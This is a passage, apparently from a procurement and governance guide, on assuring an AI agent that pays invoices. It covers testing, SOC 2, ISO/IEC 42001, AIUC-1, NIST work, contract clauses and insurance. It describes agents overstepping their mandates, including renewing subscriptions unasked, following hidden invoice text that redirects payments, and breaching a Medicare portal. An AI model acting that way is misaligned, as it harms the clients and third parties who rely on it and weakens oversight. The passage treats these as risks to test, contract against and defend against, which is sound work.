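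Repeating 3,800 trials after every edit to a prompt would be excessive. A sensible compromise is to rerun everything when the model or the tools change, and only the difficult cases when someone rewords the instructions. The retest should include new attacks as well as old ones, because a maker may have trained its new model to resist attacks that are already public. The jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests shows that a good score on public attacks can mean little. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks that beat a robust model were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, so a provider can save effort by starting with attacks that have beaten the best models available.

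### Testing before launch or during a monitored trial

In a monitored trial, the agent works on the client's real invoices and a person checks every payment before the money leaves. This largely solves the problem of making the test resemble real work, because the invoices are real and arrive in their natural proportions. The agent also has fewer cues that it is being tested.

The client can't choose which cases the agent faces during a trial. If renewal notices come twice a month, a one-month trial includes about two. Fraudsters may not know that the agent exists yet, so a month without a successful attack is very weak evidence that it can resist one. Tests before launch can include 300 renewals and a hired attacker in the same week, and nobody loses money if the agent fails. The client needs tests before launch for the difficult cases and a trial for the ordinary ones.

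If an agent handles *n* invoices in a month without a violation, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its violation rate at 3/*n*. The next month's *n* invoices could therefore still bring up to three violations on average, whether *n* is 1,200 or 20,000. With a limit of $5,000 per payment, three violations could cost the client $15,000. If that is too much, the client can lower the limit to $1,000 for the first few months, which reduces the possible loss to $3,000, and raise the limit as the clean record grows.

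This reasoning relies on the person who checks the payments, so the client should plant a few bad invoices here too. The client also has to make sure the agent stays the same throughout, because if the provider switches models in the third week, the count restarts from zero.

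## Third-party reports and certificates

A client can run its own tests on the invoice agent, but the provider is unlikely to let it check who has access to the credential vault. An outside assessor can check this. The assessor reads internal records, interviews staff and samples evidence once on behalf of many clients, then writes a report or supports a certificate that each of them can use. Providers normally choose and pay the assessor. Companies do the same with their auditors, so this doesn't disqualify the assessment, but a client should find out exactly what the assessor examined.

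### How to read an assessor's report

Five details decide how much of a report applies to a particular agent.

| What to look for | How it could go wrong for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| System boundary: the products and suppliers that the assessor examined | The report covers the provider's older chat product but not its agent service |
| Period: the dates the evidence comes from | The evidence ends in June, and the provider changed models in September |
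| Criteria: the requirements the assessor applied | They concern employees' access to servers, not payments |
| Exceptions: the cases in which a control failed | Two of 25 former employees still had working logins |
| Controls left to the client | The client must restrict who can edit the agent's payment settings |

The assessment's boundary needs particular care because one agent can depend on several companies. An assessor may exclude a supplier, for example by naming the provider's cloud host but not examining the host's controls. If the model maker or connector vendor is also excluded, the client needs separate evidence about each excluded company.

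The assessor's conclusion depends on the client operating the controls left to it. These are easy to skip because they look like boilerplate. If they include a quarterly review of the agent's tools and nobody does one, the conclusion doesn't hold for that client, however good the provider's own controls are.

### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Reports normally cover security, and the provider decides which of the other categories to add.

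The two types of report differ in what the accountant tests. Suppose the provider has a rule that two engineers must approve every change to its gateway software. For a Type I report, the accountant checks that the rule is well designed and in place on one date, such as 30 June. For a Type II report, the accountant also checks that staff followed it over a period, often six to twelve months, perhaps by checking a sample of 25 changes for two approvals each. Type II is much stronger evidence, but it usually relies on samples. Even if all 25 changes had both approvals, the failure rate across all changes could plausibly be as high as about 11%, by the same arithmetic used for behavioural tests.

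In a "clean" report, the accountant concludes that the controls met the criteria in all material respects. The report can still contain exceptions, so the client should read the individual test results as well as the opinion at the front.

Even a report with no exceptions may contain nothing about what an agent does. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls but leaves out risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. Suppose two engineers approved every change, former employees lost their logins on time, and the encryption worked, but the invoice agent renewed a $900 subscription without being asked. The renewal would not change the result of any of the accountant's tests.

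Processing integrity is the category closest to the client's concern, because it covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized. A provider could define a control under it such as "the gateway refuses any payment without an approved invoice", and the accountant would test it. A successful test would be good evidence for premise 2 of the containment argument, that each boundary enforces its written policy. A client should ask whether the report includes this category and, if so, which of its controls apply to the agent's payments.

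The reports also vary in quality. Zeltser writes that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged SOC 2's credibility. The AICPA seems to share some of this concern. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help accountants who review other firms' work identify risks in SOC 2 engagements. The AICPA has also proposed updates to the SOC 2 criteria.

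### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* explains that a certificate covers the management system, not a model or a product. The standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and the organization declares which controls apply to it. A certificate lasts three years, with an annual audit to check that the system still works.

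For the invoice agent, an auditor might check that the provider has a procedure for assessing a new agent's risks, that someone followed it, and that a named manager accepted the result. The auditor would not normally run the agent. If the provider decided that unwanted renewals were a tolerable risk, the record of that decision could count in favour of certification.

The certificate is more useful as evidence of how the provider will handle change. A provider that follows its own procedures is more likely to assess a new model before switching to it, and to tell clients about the switch. This gives some indirect support to premise 4, that the running system is the one the assessor examined. A client could ask for the record of the most recent model change to see whether the procedure works in practice.

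ISO/IEC 42001 also has the best-developed system for overseeing certifiers. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. The provider still picks its certifier, but national accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, assess certifiers' competence and impartiality.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is more relevant to the invoice agent than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 because it involves testing an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes its more than 50 controls in six domains.

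| Domain | What it covers | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Data policies, access controls, leaks | One client's vendor list appears in another client's session |
| Security | Adversarial testing, prompt injection, monitoring | Hidden text in an invoice redirects a payment |
| Safety | Harmful outputs and human review of them | The agent sends a vendor an abusive email |
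| Reliability | Invented facts and unauthorized tool calls | The agent invents an invoice number |
| Accountability | Ownership, approvals, failure plans, checks on suppliers | Nobody is responsible for stopping the agent |
| Society | Misuse for cyberattacks and threats to national security | Someone uses the agent's sandbox to attack another company |

Sigman, who works for Schellman, the first firm authorized to audit against AIUC-1, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The provider first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC then looks for gaps in their controls, helps the provider close them, and runs technical tests for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and similar failures. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether it meets the standard.

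Sensiba, another audit firm, adds that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it can get a certificate. According to Fieldguide (2026), a certified maker of audit software, the scenarios come from real incidents and the tests are run at least quarterly. A large number of scenarios limits the plausible failure rate only for the kinds of case the testers included (see the section on behavioural testing).

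AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. MCP Shield's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* reports that the second-quarter update applied the rules on tool-call authorization more directly to MCP tools, expanded logging of those calls and made monitoring of third-party access mandatory. A client should check which edition a certificate refers to, because an agent certified in January might connect to a payment tool through MCP without ever having been assessed against the newer requirements.

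These controls are relevant to an agent that pays bills, but they depend on someone defining what counts as unauthorized. A test for unauthorized tool calls would catch an unwanted renewal only if the testers knew that the client's mandate excluded it. The provider may not know this when it applies for certification, because the client might not have signed up yet.

Zeltser identifies two further weaknesses in AIUC-1. It does not define "AI agent", so the provider has considerable freedom to choose which agent, tools and data the assessment covers. Some controls in the safety and society domains also involve judgement, and documentation alone can satisfy them. Zeltser advises buyers to examine the testing behind those two domains and to ask for the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

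Finance software companies have started to adopt the standard. In November 2026, BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A customer would still need to know which BlackLine agents AIUC tested, and with which tools.

A month earlier, the AICPA and AIUC had launched a joint offering that The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as combining the two assessments. Combining them makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company providing the agent and AIUC-1 covers the agent. But it may also lead buyers to assume that the accountant vouches for both, so a client should ask whether the accountant's opinion covers AIUC's test results or only the SOC 2 controls.

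### The conflict-of-interest dispute

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that pass. Zeltser credits Zack Korman with the argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that was too strict could lose business to a rival, and this contributed to inflated ratings.

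AIUC helps the provider fix its gaps and then tests the result, so a failure may reflect badly on its own advice. ISO rules bar bodies that certify management systems from consulting on the systems they certify. Schellman, the auditor, says that it acts only as an independent assessor. This keeps Schellman out of the advisory work, but AIUC still both advises and tests.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if certified agents fail. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". This does distinguish AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not have to cover investors' losses when a highly rated bond failed.

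How much it matters depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose AIUC would earn $50,000 from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, and that a failure would lead to a claim of $1 million. If AIUC carries the whole claim, approving the agent is profitable as long as the chance of failure is below 5%, since 5% of $1 million is $50,000. If AIUC carries a tenth and other insurers carry the rest, approval is profitable up to a 50% chance of failure. (These figures are made up, and they leave out the damage that a failure would do to AIUC's reputation. The rating agencies had reputations to protect as well.)

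Goldman reports that AIUC works with insurance partners, which AIUC did not name at the time, and PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* says that the insurance goes through Lloyd's of London. Other firms may therefore bear much of any loss, and neither account gives AIUC's share. Until AIUC discloses that figure, a client should not give the founders' reply much weight. The reply also applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and a provider might want the certificate without the policy.

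An insurer can also protect itself from a risky agent by charging more. Goldman describes premiums that reflect how safe each system is. Accurate premiums could keep AIUC's insurance business healthy even if some certified agents were fairly dangerous, and the client would see only that those agents had passed. The policy's price and exclusions might therefore be more informative than the certificate.

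The auditor is a separate firm, but this only partly answers the objection. The provider picks the auditor from firms that AIUC has accredited, so the auditor has reasons to please both. PowerToFly argues that the insurance gives the auditor "real skin in the game", but a different company, the insurer, pays the claims.

Some descriptions also make the auditors' accreditation look stronger than it is. AI Era's *AIUC-1* calls Schellman the first "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor". Schellman says that its ANAB accreditation is for ISO 42001 and calls itself an "authorized auditor" of AIUC-1. BSI's page offering AIUC-1 audits, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, advertises three accreditations, all for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI labels them correctly, but a hurried buyer could easily assume that they also cover AIUC-1.

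KPMG, which holds a certificate itself, says that AIUC developed the standard with the Cloud Security Alliance, MITRE and the law firm Orrick, and that AIUC's consortium includes more than 250 security leaders. Outside contributors make it less likely that the requirements are trivial, but they don't decide whether a particular agent passes.

Kvist compares AIUC with the independent bodies that crash-test cars: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". Car insurers, who pay for crashes, fund the best-known American example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whereas AIUC's applicants pay for their own assessments. AIUC is more like UL, a product-safety laboratory that Kvist's company also cites as a model, because manufacturers pay UL to test their products. UL still became trusted, so provider-paid testing can work, though UL had decades to build its record.

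AIUC's test results still have some value. A client can ask for the raw counts, the pass mark and the share of agents that fail on their first attempt. If almost every applicant passes after AIUC's help, AIUC may be good at fixing agents, or its tests may be easy. The client could tell which by having someone else repeat a few of the tests.

### Where public standards stand

A standard from a public body would avoid some of these conflicts, but the United States has no such standard ready for agents. The most relevant work is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which launched a programme in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards, support open-source protocols and fund research into agent security and identity (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). NIST's guidelines are to be voluntary.

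| NIST work | Available in early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme description, requests for comment and related papers | A programme, not a standard |
| Control overlays for agents | Concept paper, and an outline for predictive AI | Both agent overlays are still only proposed |
| Agent identity and authorization | Concept paper and blog posts | Concept paper is a draft |
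| Incident practices, with two other agencies | Version 1.0 | Published, voluntary |

The overlays may become the most useful of these for a client. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to suit a particular kind of system. The overlays proposed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* include one for single agents and another for groups of agents. The outline NIST released in January 2026 is for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, so it is little help with an agent that pays invoices.

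The title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed the project in October but did not change earlier documents, so a client looking for its work on agents has to search under both names.

The identity project addresses the problem, described earlier, that many businesses can't tell whether a person or an agent took an action. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) said that NIST was "interested in launching" a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Comments closed in April. NIST has since begun a series of blog posts on the subject, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (27 October 2026).

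Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project does not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might. The project could therefore help a client identify its own invoice agent sooner than it could help with an unknown vendor's agent that emails about a bill.

The most finished document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices include validating the systems that monitor agents and rechecking containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train and evaluate very capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to businesses that deploy such agents.

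Their definition of a control incident includes significant actions that break "explicit or implicit" policies on the scope of a task, which is close to what this reference calls a mandate. But it excludes actions that an attacker directed. If the invoice agent signed a large contract on its own initiative, that could be a control incident, but paying a fraudster because of hidden text in an invoice would not be. A client that borrows the definition for its own reporting rules would need to add attacker-directed actions.

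Providers can't get a certificate for following any of these documents, so a client should treat a claim that an agent is "NIST certified" as mistaken or dishonest. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's initiatives are not binding but often influence procurement standards and what regulators expect. For now, a client can use the documents as a source of questions for providers.

### An example: the right provider, the wrong agent

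In December 2026, a provider offers the client a clean SOC 2 Type II report covering security and confidentiality for the year to 30 June 2026. It also offers an AIUC-1 certificate from March for a customer-support agent that ran on an earlier model and could search help articles and open support tickets. The invoice agent runs on a newer model and can read invoices, update vendor records and make payments.

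| What the client wants to know | What it may infer |
|---|---|
| Does the provider control its employees' access to client data? | Probably yes up to June, if the invoice service is inside the report's boundary |
| Did those controls continue after June? | Likely, but the report has no evidence of it |
| Will the gateway refuse a $5,001 payment? | Nothing, unless a control in the report covers that gateway |
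| Does the agent resist hidden instructions? | The provider has had an agent tested for this, but the result belongs to another agent |
| Will the agent leave renewals alone? | Nothing |

For the months after June, the provider may offer a "bridge letter" stating that its controls have not changed significantly. The provider's management writes this letter and the accountant does not test it, so it is not audit evidence.

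The different tools matter more than the older model. If only the model had changed, the client could treat the old results as a rough guide and ask AIUC's testers to repeat the tests. But the support agent had no payment tool, so it could not have made an unauthorized payment in any test. Its clean record on payments is therefore no evidence that an agent with a payment tool would stay within its mandate.

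Some of the evidence may still apply, such as AIUC's tests of a sandbox or session log that both agents use with the same settings. The audit also gives some reason to think the provider can respond to findings, especially if the provider shares what AIUC asked it to fix.

The certificate is nine months old, so the provider should have results from at least two quarterly retests. If the September retest used the newer model, the client can learn something about how well that model resists hidden instructions, though only with the support agent's tools. The client should then ask the provider to include the invoice agent in the next retest, connect its payment tool to a test account, and add renewal notices to the cases. If the provider can't arrange that, the client can run its own test by sending 20 renewal notices through the test account, which would give it more information about renewals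 than either document.

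## Contract terms and insurance

If the invoice agent leaves all 20 test renewals alone but then renews a $900 subscription in service, the vendor can probably hold the client to the deal, because the agent appeared to have authority. Whether the client can recover any of that money from the provider depends on their contract. The contract can also serve as evidence that the agent will stay within its mandate, since a provider that agrees to pay whenever its agent oversteps presumably doesn't expect to pay often.

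### Does accepting liability show confidence?

Suppose a provider charges $120,000 a year, and a serious failure would cost the client $900,000. If the provider agrees to cover the whole loss, a 1% yearly chance of failure costs it $9,000 a year on average. A 10% chance costs it $90,000, three-quarters of what the client pays. Only a provider with good controls can afford this promise, so a client should be able to treat it as evidence of good controls.

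A provider's agreement to a contract clause is evidence that its agent will stay within its mandate only if the provider knows its own risk. In *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), which concerns firms that build agents into a client's systems, the law firm Mayer Brown writes that "Neither party can model the risk well" because the technology is new and its variability makes it hard to test. A provider that believes its failure rate is 1% when it is really 10% will sign the same clause as a provider that has correctly measured a rate of 1%.

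The provider may also have insured the risk. Signing the contract then costs the provider a premium, which reflects the insurer's opinion of the controls more than the provider's.

A provider that promises to cover a client's losses may be unable to pay. A startup with $300,000 in the bank can promise to cover $10 million because it can't lose more than it has. A weak company therefore risks less money by making this promise than a strong one does, which is the opposite of what the client needs. A flaw in a shared gateway could also hit 500 clients in the same week, and if each lost $900,000, claims would total $450 million. A client that relies on such a promise should ask for the provider's accounts or proof of its insurance.

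A refusal is not very informative either, because refusing is standard. The client could learn more by asking what a higher limit would cost. If the provider would raise its liability limit from $120,000 to $900,000 for another $10,000 a year, it is acting as if the yearly chance of such a loss is at most about 1.3% ($10,000 divided by the extra $780,000). A refusal to quote any price may mean only that the salesperson has no power to negotiate.

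### What the standard terms provide

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on "dots and related agentic features". The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give these features, and is responsible for what they do, including purchases and payments. The customer must also supervise them in a way that suits the task, and take payment errors to its bank or payment provider. The section doesn't list the related features, so a client should ask whether they include the Agents API. The answer may make little difference to the client's responsibility, because OpenAI's general services agreement, published in May 2025, already makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account.

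Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have a similar effect through general wording. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and decides where a person should review the output.

Docker's agreement, updated in August (Docker, 2026), is much more explicit and makes the customer solely responsible for an agent's autonomous actions, "regardless of whether the action was anticipated, authorized in advance, or foreseeable". If a third party sues Docker over something the customer's agent did, even inside a Docker sandbox, the customer must defend Docker and pay the damages.

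| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | It will match its documentation in all material respects | None, supplied "as is" | Almost none, supplied "as is" |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded, with a few exceptions | Excluded | Excluded |
| Limit on total liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid for that service in the previous 12 months |
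| Claims by outsiders that the provider will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | US patents and copyrights |

The OpenAI column comes from the May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas tracks changes to such documents, and its *OpenAI Business Terms* shows the same limit and the same exclusion of indirect losses in the version dated January 2026. The US government negotiated its own version, approved in April 2026, which adds exceptions for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence, and drops the customer's duty to cover claims against OpenAI. That version keeps the 12-month limit, so a mid-sized company probably won't get it removed either.

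Other vendors also place responsibility for agents on the customer. WalkMe, an enterprise software company in the SAP group, makes the customer responsible for "the actions and outcomes" of its agents. Cloudways, which hosts managed agents, accepts no liability for harm from exposed model keys, even if the agent itself exposed them, and makes the customer pay for runaway workflows.

Liability terms vary. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* reports that the software company Splunk appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors changes in vendors' terms, so it benefits from alarming its readers, but its summary is a useful starting point. It also reports that JPMorgan's terms of use hold users responsible for an agent that "exceeds the authority you gave it". A client whose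 agent deals directly with the client's bank may therefore find that the bank has also disclaimed liability for any loss.

Docker lists "failure of security mechanisms" among the indirect losses it won't pay for. A client can't treat the contract as evidence that Docker's sandboxes work when Docker has excluded much of the loss that would follow if they didn't. Such wording is common in software contracts, and the sandboxes may still be excellent.

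Clients get even less protection for products still in testing. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services and warns that they have not gone through the same security measures and audits as its other services. A client should check whether each feature it relies on is still in preview, since a finished product can include a gateway or log that is.

### A $900,000 loss under a $120,000 cap

Suppose a fraudster gets new bank details into the client's vendor records. Over three nights the agent makes 120 payments of $5,000 to the fraudster's accounts, or $600,000 in all. The real vendors, still unpaid, stop delivering, and the client loses another $300,000 in profit.

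| Step | Most the client can recover |
|---|---|
| Whole loss | $900,000 |
| Without the lost profit, which the terms exclude | $600,000 |
| After the cap of 12 months' fees | $120,000 |
| If the client can't show that the provider broke a promise | $0 |

At best, the client recovers about 13% of its loss and bears the other $780,000. The last row may well be the realistic one, because the gateway worked as the client had configured it. Every payment was for an allowed amount and went to a listed vendor's account on file.

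Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* explains that under English law the usual standards, such as reasonable care or good industry practice, cover how the supplier built and maintained the agent but don't guarantee what the agent does. Even if the supplier fell short of them, the customer must also prove that this failure caused the agent to act as it did, which is difficult when an AI system may not behave the same way twice.

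The cap can also be lower than it looks, because all three companies base it on fees already paid. If the client pays $10,000 a month and the fraud happens after three months, the cap is $30,000. The client therefore has the least protection in the first months, when it also has the least evidence about the agent. Usage-based pricing can lower the cap further. If an agent costs $200 a month to run, the cap after a full year is $2,400, less than half of one maximum payment.

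### Writing the mandate into the contract

A client who claims that an agent overstepped its mandate has to show what the mandate was. The simplest way is to attach the mandate to the contract as a schedule. Auge's *Agentic AI*, a note from the law firm Vorys, suggests sorting the agent's actions into four categories. For the invoice agent, the schedule might look like this:

| Category | Action |
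|---|---|
| Autonomous | Pay an approved invoice of up to $5,000 to a listed vendor |
| Recommend only | Renew a subscription that is about to lapse |
| Act after human approval | Pay a late fee, or pay a vendor whose bank account has changed |
| Prohibited | Change the vendor list or the payment limits |

Auge also suggests a list of acts that the agent is never allowed to carry out, such as accepting a third party's legal terms on the customer's behalf. That prohibition would cover many renewals. The schedule can't list every action, so it should require human approval for any action it doesn't list.

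This is useful even if nobody ever makes a claim, because the client and provider have to agree on what counts as overstepping before either has money at stake. Testers can then use that definition to count violations.

### A warranty that named limits work

A warranty is a promise in the contract that something is true. For the invoice agent, the most useful one would state that the gateway will refuse any payment above $5,000 and any payment to a vendor not on the list. Such a warranty avoids both problems of proof that Bristows describes. A bank statement showing a $7,000 payment by the agent would establish the breach, and the cause would also be clear, because a working gateway would have stopped the payment whatever the model did.

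A provider that has tested its gateway should find this promise easy to make. If it refuses, the client should ask which part of the limit the provider is unsure of. A contract is also most useful as evidence here, because the provider can judge much more reliably whether a fixed rule works than how a model will behave.

OpenAI's standard promise that its services will match their documentation gives the client partial assurance. If a network setting doesn't block unlisted hosts as documented, the client can argue that OpenAI broke its promise. Documentation changes often, so the client should keep dated copies of the pages it relies on.

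Promises about the agent's judgement need measurable limits. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary software contracts promise availability, and recommends adding measures such as error rates. A provider could promise, for example, no more than one wrong payment in 5,000. Mayer Brown suggests acceptance tests on an agreed set of cases with agreed thresholds. By the rule of three, the agent would have to handle about 15,000 independent test cases without an error to support a limit of one in 5,000 with 95% confidence, so the provider may prefer to promise a less strict limit.

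### What "knowingly" does to a promise

Auge proposes that the provider commit to running the service so that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its authorization, monetary limit, data access or approval requirements. This would be an excellent clause without the word "knowingly", because the client could then test it by, for example, sending a $5,001 payment to the gateway when the limit is $5,000 and checking whether it is blocked.

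A promise that an agent will not knowingly exceed its authority covers only cases in which the agent recognizes a limit and goes past it anyway. An agent that follows hidden text in an invoice doesn't know that it is exceeding its authority, and neither does one that renews a subscription because that seems to help with its task. The promise therefore excludes the cases that clients have most reason to worry about, which are also more common.

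Even that case would be hard to prove, because the main evidence would be the model's own written reasoning. A provider could also argue that software doesn't know anything, in which case the agent can never break the promise. A court might instead decide that the word refers to the provider's knowledge. Auge doesn't explain the choice.

It is reasonable for a provider to want to qualify its promise. If a manager approves a fake invoice, the agent cannot tell that the payment is improper, and it would be unfair to hold the provider to a limit that depends on hidden facts. But the parties can treat the limits separately. The provider can promise without qualification that the gateway enforces the limit on amount and the vendor list, and promise reasonable care over matters of purpose, such as telling a bill from a renewal.

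### Access to logs, audits and a way to stop

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that under older technology contracts a client may have no right to see an agent's logs, suspend the agent, or get the provider's help in an investigation. Mayer Brown's list of what a client should be able to see includes activity logs, tool-use records, prompts, model versions and test results. The contract should also specify the format of these records and how long the provider must keep them.

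These rights need to outlast the contract. OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the end of their agreement. A client that cancels after a bad payment could lose the records it needs to explain the payment, so it should export them before cancelling.

Faegre Drinker notes that software vendors typically keep the right to audit customers for licence compliance but give customers no right to audit them. Docker, for example, can inspect a customer's usage records on ten days' notice. By contrast, OpenAI gives customers its latest independent audit reports once a year on written request. That is probably enough for most clients in normal times, but they should ask for a right to more information after an incident.

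A client may need permission to run its own tests. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures", with no exception for testing. A penetration test of the sandbox could therefore breach the contract, and such a breach would also remove the client's protection against claims for indirect losses. OpenAI seems unlikely to pursue a client for a careful connection test in the client's own account, but it still makes sense to get written permission first.

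The standard terms let the provider suspend the service. Anthropic can do so if it reasonably believes there is a risk to the service, and it accepts no liability for the consequences, so the client needs another way to pay its bills during a suspension. The client should have a matching right to stop the agent at once without breaking the contract. Mayer Brown recommends naming the people who can suspend an agent, reduce its authority or return it to an earlier version. If the provider promises to act on a stop request within a set time, such as ten minutes, the client can test that promise in a drill.

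### Notice of incidents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The government was not the agent's client, so it had no contract for the agent that could have required earlier notice.

The notice clause in a client's contract may not help. Docker promises to report a confirmed security breach without undue delay, and within 24 hours where possible if the breach involves customer data. That is fast compared with the Medicare case, but the period starts only when Docker confirms the breach, which could be long after the first warning. The clause also may not apply when an agent pays the wrong vendor, since that may not be a security breach.

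A better clause for the invoice agent would start the notice period when the provider first has reason to suspect a problem, and would cover any action outside the mandate schedule. It should require a short first notice within a day or so and let the explanation follow, because a provider that must explain everything at once will wait until it can. Delay matters a great deal for an agent that works every night: at 40 payments a night, it could make about 2,500 in the roughly nine weeks from the end of June to the start of September.

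The clause should also cover harm to outsiders. If the invoice agent damaged a vendor's records, the vendor, like the Australian government, would have no contract with the provider. It would depend on the provider telling the client and the client passing the information on. The client also needs to hear about incidents at other companies that involve the same gateway or sandbox, since its own agent could have a similar incident.

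A reporting deadline doesn't make a provider check its logs, though. The false police tip described earlier was in Anthropic's logs for 72 days before the company found it, and a 24-hour reporting clause would have had no effect during that time.

### Notice before the agent changes

Hunton's *"Rogue" AI Agents* advises customers to find out whether the provider can materially change what an agent does through new models, features or connections. The standard terms give customers little protection against such changes. OpenAI promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that makes the agent more capable doesn't trigger this clause, even though it may let the agent do things the client never tested.

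For the invoice agent, the client could ask for 30 days' notice of any new model or tool, access to the new version in a test account, and the right to stay on the old version until the tests are done. Providers can reasonably object that they can't keep old models running forever for every client, and that some changes are urgent security fixes. As a compromise, the contract could guarantee the old version for a fixed period and let the provider make emergency changes immediately, as long as it reports them the same day. The client can lower the agent's payment limit until retesting is done.

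### Indemnities and higher caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of event. Standard indemnities cover intellectual property claims, so they do not help a client whose agent has paid the wrong people. Auge proposes an indemnity for unauthorized agent actions that result from the provider's breach of its commitments or from the failure of safeguards it controls.

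If a bug in the provider's gateway lets through a $50,000 payment, Auge's indemnity applies. Coverage for the $900 renewal is less certain. If the gateway had no rule about renewals, no safeguard failed, so the indemnity would cover the client only if the provider had also committed to keeping the agent within the mandate schedule. The clause should state that it covers the client's own losses as well as claims by outsiders, because people sometimes read indemnities as covering only outsiders' claims.

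Mayer Brown describes "super caps", which are higher limits for certain kinds of loss. A $1 million super cap would raise the client's best recovery in the fraud example from $120,000 to $600,000. The lost profit would still be excluded unless the parties also changed that exclusion. As Bristows warns, a higher cap helps only if the supplier is liable for a breach, so the warranty is worth negotiating before the cap.

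The client can also close the gap itself. If its payment system limited the agent to $20,000 a night, the same three-night fraud would have cost $60,000 in payments, well within the ordinary cap. That limit costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to pay.

### The providers' case for caps

Providers have good reasons to limit their liability. The client decides what the agent can access and how much it can spend, so it would be strange for the provider to pay for losses that happened because the client forgot to set a limit.

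The losses can also be far larger than the fees. A provider that earns $120,000 from a client and carries a $900,000 risk would have to charge more, and careful clients would pay for careless ones unless the provider could tell them apart. Clifford Chance, which advises buyers of these services, accepts that there is often a trade-off between price and a fair division of liability.

Mayer Brown suggests that whoever has the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of the risk. On that principle, the client would bear more of the risk for payment limits and vendor lists, which it controls, and the provider would bear more for the gateway, the vault and the choice of model, which the client can't inspect or change. A single cap of one year's fees doesn't reflect this difference. A fairer contract would keep that low cap for failures in what the client controls and set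 a much higher one for failures in what the provider controls. Some losses will have several causes, such as a bad vendor record combined with a model update, and Mayer Brown concedes that the principle is often hard to apply.

It is also unclear how far courts will uphold the current disclaimers. Bristows thinks terms requiring human review make sense for an agent that often hands work back to people, but is unsure how courts would treat them once the agent no longer does so. English courts are reluctant to read a contract in a way that makes the supplier's main obligation meaningless.

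Faegre Drinker proposes instead that the client buy the finished work. For example, an outsourcing company would pay the client's invoices, using an agent if it liked, and would answer for mistakes as it would for its staff's. The model maker's terms don't prevent this. As Loyal Agents notes, a company that builds on someone else's model can accept duties that the model maker doesn't. The outsourcing company would then have to cover whatever it owed its client but couldn't recover from the model maker, and would presumably charge for that.

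### Insurance

In February 2026, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs became the first to obtain insurance backed by an AIUC-1 certificate. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the policy covers the actions of the ElevenLabs agents that customers deploy. The article doesn't give the policy's limit or exclusions, or explain whether a customer can claim on it directly. The value of the insurance to a customer depends on those details.

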